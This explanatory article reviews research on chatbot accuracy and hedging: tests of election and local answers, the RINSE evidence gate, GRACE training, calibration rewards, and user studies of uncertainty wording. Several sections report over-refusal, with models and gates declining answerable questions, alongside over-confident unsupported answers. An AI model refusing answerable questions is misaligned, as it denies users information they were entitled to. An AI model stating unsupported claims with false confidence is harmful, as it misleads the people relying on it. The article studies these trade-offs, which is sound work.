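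The products also changed between tests. ChatGPT did poorly in March and well in June, but the two results may come from different models, and the earlier test used the free consumer service while the later one used an API with search switched on. Either difference could have affected the results more than the questions did. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked each question only once, and models can answer the same question differently the next time.

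Results also depend on how a test defines an error. In the October test, 13.9% of answers from seven chatbots contained outdated or inaccurate information, while Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers from eight. The products in the two tests could still be equally reliable. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with three claims has a 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% chance of containing an error, and an answer with ten claims has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance. A test that encourages long answers and counts any mistake will therefore make every product look worse, and it will rank assistants that give longer answers below equally accurate ones that give shorter answers.

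An older test, AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), also found no clear winners among five models, although GPT-4 did better than the others, with inaccuracies in one answer in five. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reported that workshop participants rated more than half of all answers inaccurate.

Most of these tests rank products by their errors without giving a refusal rate for each one, so readers can't tell whether a product with few errors answered correctly or declined to answer. In 2024, for example, a browser test would have ranked Gemini near the top because it said almost nothing about the elections there, while a test through the API would have found errors in about half of its answers.

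## Can assistants learn to hedge only when they should?

Assistants can learn to hedge more selectively, but they usually end up giving fewer right answers. In one test, after training, a small model flagged missing evidence in 82 more cases but gave 55 fewer right answers. Even a well-placed hedge may not help, because people often misread hedges, skip them or don't know what to do next.

The simplest fixes have limits. Telling a model to abstain works in some tests and fails in others. A list of real venues stops a model from inventing them, but someone has to compile the list first, and asking the same question several times multiplies the computation needed. Researchers have therefore tried checking the evidence before the model writes, and training models to hedge better.

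### Checking the evidence before writing

Chen, Hua and Xiao tested 12 open models, which answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient evidence. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the highest of these refusal rates, but it also answered 53.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence. It was bad at telling the two kinds of question apart, so making it more cautious overall would have led it to answer fewer questions with insufficient evidence but also to refuse more questions with sufficient evidence.

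Chen, Hua and Xiao propose leaving the decision to a separate program that runs before the model writes anything. They argue that whether passages are sufficient to answer a question doesn't depend on which model reads them. If the question asks when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the passages name him but omit his birth year, they are insufficient even for a model that has memorized the year. Training that rewards right answers would teach that model to answer anyway and teach a model that hasn't memorized the year to abstain. Both would learn to respond based on what they know instead of judging the evidence. Developers would also have to repeat the training for every new model, and later training can weaken its effect.

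A test on invented news supports the argument. No model could remember these events, so only the passages could supply an answer. Four methods that judge whether the passages are sufficient from an answer the model has already written scored 0.503 to 0.520, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers' own program, which reads only the question and the passages, scored 0.773. However, the four methods mostly relied on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model's answers might have been more informative.

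The program would discard a correct birth year if it came from the model's memory and the passages didn't support it. A user who cares only whether the answer is right might object. Such omissions are a real loss for questions about famous directors, but a much smaller one for questions about a small town's library, because the model's memory probably contains nothing useful about it.

The program is called RINSE, and it works in four steps:

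1. It splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match for each piece in the passages.
2. A small model looks for text that could serve as an answer and compares the best candidate with the option of "no answer."
3. A slightly larger model reads the question and the five most relevant passages together. The program measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient evidence produced during training.
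4. The program adjusts the three scores for the number of passages and adds them up.

If someone asks when the Harrow Creek library closes on Saturdays, and the search returns a page with only its weekday hours, the first check should find no good match for "Saturdays." The second might fail because "5 p.m." looks like an answer. It did fail on the invented news, where it scored 0.508, because the articles still contained plausible answers after the researchers removed the needed fact.

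Averaged over six datasets, RINSE ranked the sufficient passages above the insufficient ones 83.7% of the time. The best earlier method scored 74.6%, and GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence was enough, scored 78.4%. RINSE's lead over Luna is less impressive than it looks because Luna answered only yes or no. It often gave both sides of a pair the same answer, which counted as half a point, and it ranked the wrong side higher in at most about 9% of pairs. RINSE's finer scores avoid most ties, but a product would also have to turn them into a yes or a no.

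The more practical test used RINSE as a gate in front of the 12 models. The gate reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. Some of the answers it blocked in sufficient cases would have been wrong anyway.

The gate stops more unsupported answers than supported ones only if more than about 38% of questions lack sufficient evidence. The share was well below that in one of the question sets that Joren and colleagues labeled and well above it in another, so the same gate could do net harm in one product and net good in another. The share should be higher where local information is scarce.

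RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds for a typical question, so a product could also use a low score as a signal to search again instead of refusing. Unlike a block on all election questions, it responds to the evidence rather than the topic. But it can't detect a false page, because evidence can be sufficient to answer a question without being true.

### Training a model to notice what is missing

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the model itself to judge the evidence. They started with questions for which people had already marked the passages containing the answer, and ran several search tools on each question to get varied results. They then randomly split the cases in half. In one half, they made sure the marked passages were present, replacing the lowest-ranked results if necessary. In the other, they replaced the marked passages with unhelpful ones.

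This kept the number of passages the same and most of them relevant, so the model couldn't learn to abstain only when the text was obviously off-topic. It may still have learned other shortcuts. When Chen, Hua and Xiao built similar pairs from the same source, HotpotQA, a program that only counted how many of the question's important words appeared in the passages picked the version with sufficient information 94.1% of the time.

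During training, the model earned its reward in stages, and a mistake at one stage cut it off from the rest.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the required format | 0 |
| Follows the format but misjudges the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly flags insufficient evidence | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus points for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer |

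When a model trained with GRACE flags insufficient evidence, it can still offer a guess from memory with a warning attached. Chen, Hua and Xiao criticize training that teaches a model what it remembers and cite GRACE as an example, but this criticism largely doesn't apply because GRACE's reward ignores whether the guess is right. Their point about having to retrain every new model still applies.

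Zhao and colleagues tested two small models on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and on HotpotQA. Before training, each model's prompt included three examples, one of which showed a refusal. Another model graded the answers.

| Model and test | Flagged insufficient evidence | Answered correctly when evidence was present |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 42.2% → 74.9% | 78.8% → 74.3% |
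| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 60.8% → 66.2% | 89.5% → 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 30.7% → 74.5% | 70.6% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 89.2% → 44.6% | 27.4% → 88.9% |

The percentages in the first row show the trade described at the start. Qwen flagged 188 of the 251 QASPER questions that lacked the evidence, up from 106, but correctly answered only 891 of the 1,200 that had it, down from 946. That is a good trade if an unsupported answer does at least as much harm as a lost right answer. In a product where the evidence is nearly always present, the losses would outweigh the gains.

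The last row shows the opposite result. Before training, Llama was so cautious on HotpotQA that it answered barely a quarter of the answerable questions correctly. Training made it far more useful but halved the rate at which it flagged missing evidence. The method's effect therefore depends on how a model behaved before training, and it doesn't always make models more careful.

With other training methods, a lopsided reward produced models that did well on either answerable or unanswerable questions, but not both. TrustAlign, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, got Qwen3-4B to flag 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, but the model answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones correctly. ARENA, whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence, produced a version of Llama that answered 87.8% of the answerable questions correctly but flagged none of the unanswerable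 ones.

Training isn't always necessary. With only the prompt, DeepSeek's much larger chat model flagged 72.1% of the unanswerable QASPER questions and correctly answered 69.3% of the answerable ones, not far behind the trained Qwen. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once and lacked the resources to train larger models, so it is unclear how much GRACE would improve a leading model.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

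GRACE teaches a yes-or-no judgment, but a model can also learn to state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = *r* − (*q* − *r*)²

where *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confident right answer earns nearly 1, and a confident wrong one loses nearly 1.

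Suppose a model's answer that Harrow Creek's bins go out on Tuesday has a 20% chance of being right. Stating 95% confidence loses 0.52 points on average, while stating 20% gains 0.04. In general, if an answer has a chance *p* of being right, stating a confidence of *p* earns the highest average reward, which is *p*².

Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Some earlier methods rewarded only calibration, so a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and claiming 0% confidence, which would score zero under this method.

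The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They compared the resulting model with the untrained one and with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers.

| | Untrained | Ordinary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
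| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six unfamiliar tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six unfamiliar tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same error it would have had if it had reported 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration reward nearly eliminated this error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

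Calibration alone doesn't make hedging selective, because the model must also give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained model assigned the higher confidence to the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would therefore often hedge on right answers while stating wrong ones without a hedge.

The model always answers under this method, so it has no refusal rate. Over-abstention can arise later, if a product hides answers below some level of confidence. Calibration lets a developer predict the effect of hiding them. Of ten answers marked "40% sure," about four should be right, so hiding all ten would lose about four right answers and avoid about six wrong ones. On unfamiliar tests, the stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error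 is often high. Questions about small towns would probably be unfamiliar too.

More accurate confidence estimates also require longer answers. The trained model used 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a typical HotpotQA answer, up from 92, because it analyzed its own uncertainty first. Without that analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose to 0.09, which might be a reasonable compromise for a product that has to be fast. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the same kind of reward but also draws on the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

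Most assistants don't show users a confidence percentage, so they would have to express their confidence in words. They are not good at this by default. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a training method that made models' hedging words match their confidence better.

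### What models know and what users believe

A model's confidence predicts whether its answer is right much better than readers' judgments do. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

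Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while the participants' confidence was higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. The models' confidence reflected something about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey. The models tested were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

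Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. If that applies to local questions, an invented closing time for a clinic would be more convincing alongside an invented paragraph about the clinic's services and parking.

The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure." Participants adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's real confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this using existing responses and did not run a new test with an assistant that hedged properly.

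But participants did not answer more questions correctly themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they had to choose an answer after seeing the model's, and most lacked the knowledge to improve on it. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Hedges seem to help more when people can check the answer. In an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that linked to sources. Those who saw answers beginning with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…" agreed with the system less often and gave more right answers than people who saw no hedges. The researchers attribute the improvement to people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, though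 they still accepted some.

The impersonal "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects than the first-person "I'm not sure", and they were not statistically significant. The impersonal wording could suggest that the facts are in dispute rather than that the system is unsure of them. The first-person wording is also more accurate for local questions, such as a clinic's hours, because the receptionist knows the answer even when the system doesn't.

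Kim and colleagues added hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so the hedges carried no information about which answers to doubt. The benefit must have come from people being more careful in general. That caution helps when many answers are wrong, but it would help less, or even do harm, if nearly all were right.

Numerical confidence labels are also ambiguous. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about confidence labels on chatbot answers. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. One participant believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Someone who believed this and saw "95% confident" next to a time from an outdated directory would be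 less likely to make the phone call that could correct it.

### A familiar name in the citation

Some people treat a citation as proof of an answer rather than a way to check it. According to Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, some of the twenty news users in CJR's account called their trust "a transitive property," meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI that cited it.

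For local questions, judging sources by name could lead users to trust the wrong one. A national review site is more familiar than a clinic's own website. If the review site lists the clinic's old hours and the clinic's website lists the new ones, a user who judges by name will trust the old ones. Such a user could also trust a fake local newspaper with a plausible title.

Sources still seem to help on balance. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources. This may be because enough participants opened them. Several people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the relevant excerpt beside the claim instead of a bare link, which would save them from having to open the source.

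### Two answers about a clinic

Suppose someone asks when the clinic in fictional Harrow Creek closes on Fridays, and the only page the assistant finds is an old county directory. It could answer with a generic disclaimer:

> The clinic closes at 6 p.m. on Fridays. AI can make mistakes, so check important information.

Or it could give a specific hedge:

> A county directory from March 2024 gives 6 p.m. as the Friday closing time. I couldn't find the clinic's current hours, so I'd call the front desk before you go.

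Both answers give the same time, but the second also states that the current hours are missing, dates the source, and suggests calling the front desk. People know that opening hours change, so the date lets them judge whether a listing from 2024 is good enough for a flu shot or an urgent visit. Calling the front desk gives them a way to get the right answer, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked.

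Neither RINSE nor GRACE would reliably produce the second answer. Both check whether the passages contain an answer, and the directory does. The assistant would also need to check the page's date, and if the page has none, it should say so instead of guessing.

There is little direct evidence that such a hedge changes what people do. Warren and colleagues tested something similar in an experiment with 5,151 Americans. One version of a gardening answer included a warning that few sources gave the same instructions and a suggestion to check a trusted gardening resource. Others showed only a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. Confidence and source cues had small effects on how people first judged the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. But the researchers asked about people's impressions and did not measure whether anyone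 would have checked the advice.

### The case against more hedging

Hedges can make people reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a response stopped people from relying on it too much, but also made them more likely to reject correct responses. Figures in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggest that wording can have a large effect, with people relying on an answer about 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's." If an assistant introduced the clinic's correct hours with the first phrase, almost nobody would use them.

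Hedges can also backfire. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them find errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations between facts led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking. Someone who sees a warning about the clinic's hours might likewise assume that the unmarked address is correct. This is a good reason for a hedge to include a next step, though the experiment didn't test whether one would help.

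A more familiar objection is that users are impatient, and an assistant that ends every answer by telling them to check elsewhere loses some of the convenience they use it for. All twenty people in the interviews Hagar described preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, and they accepted some inaccuracy in exchange for convenience. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted that she probably wouldn't check sources when in a rush.

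Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 American chatbot users whether checking AI answers takes too much time, and the average response was almost exactly neutral. For everyday needs such as recipes and trip planning, 59% said it was important to know that a chatbot lacked confidence, and 79% said so for health advice. Most people apparently want to be warned, though they may not act on the warnings.

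The hardest objection to assess is that people learn to ignore warnings. Each participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw only one example, so the results can't show how people respond to their fiftieth hedge. But arithmetic can show when ignoring hedges would be sensible. Suppose an assistant hedges on 90% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones.

| | Well-documented city | Thinly documented town |
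|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 9 | 54 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 27 | 12 |
| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | 25% | 82% |

In the city, someone who phoned to check every hedged answer would find the assistant right three times out of four, and might reasonably stop phoning. In the town, more than four calls in five would correct a wrong answer. But the same person may ask about both places, and would carry the habit of ignoring hedges from the city to the town.
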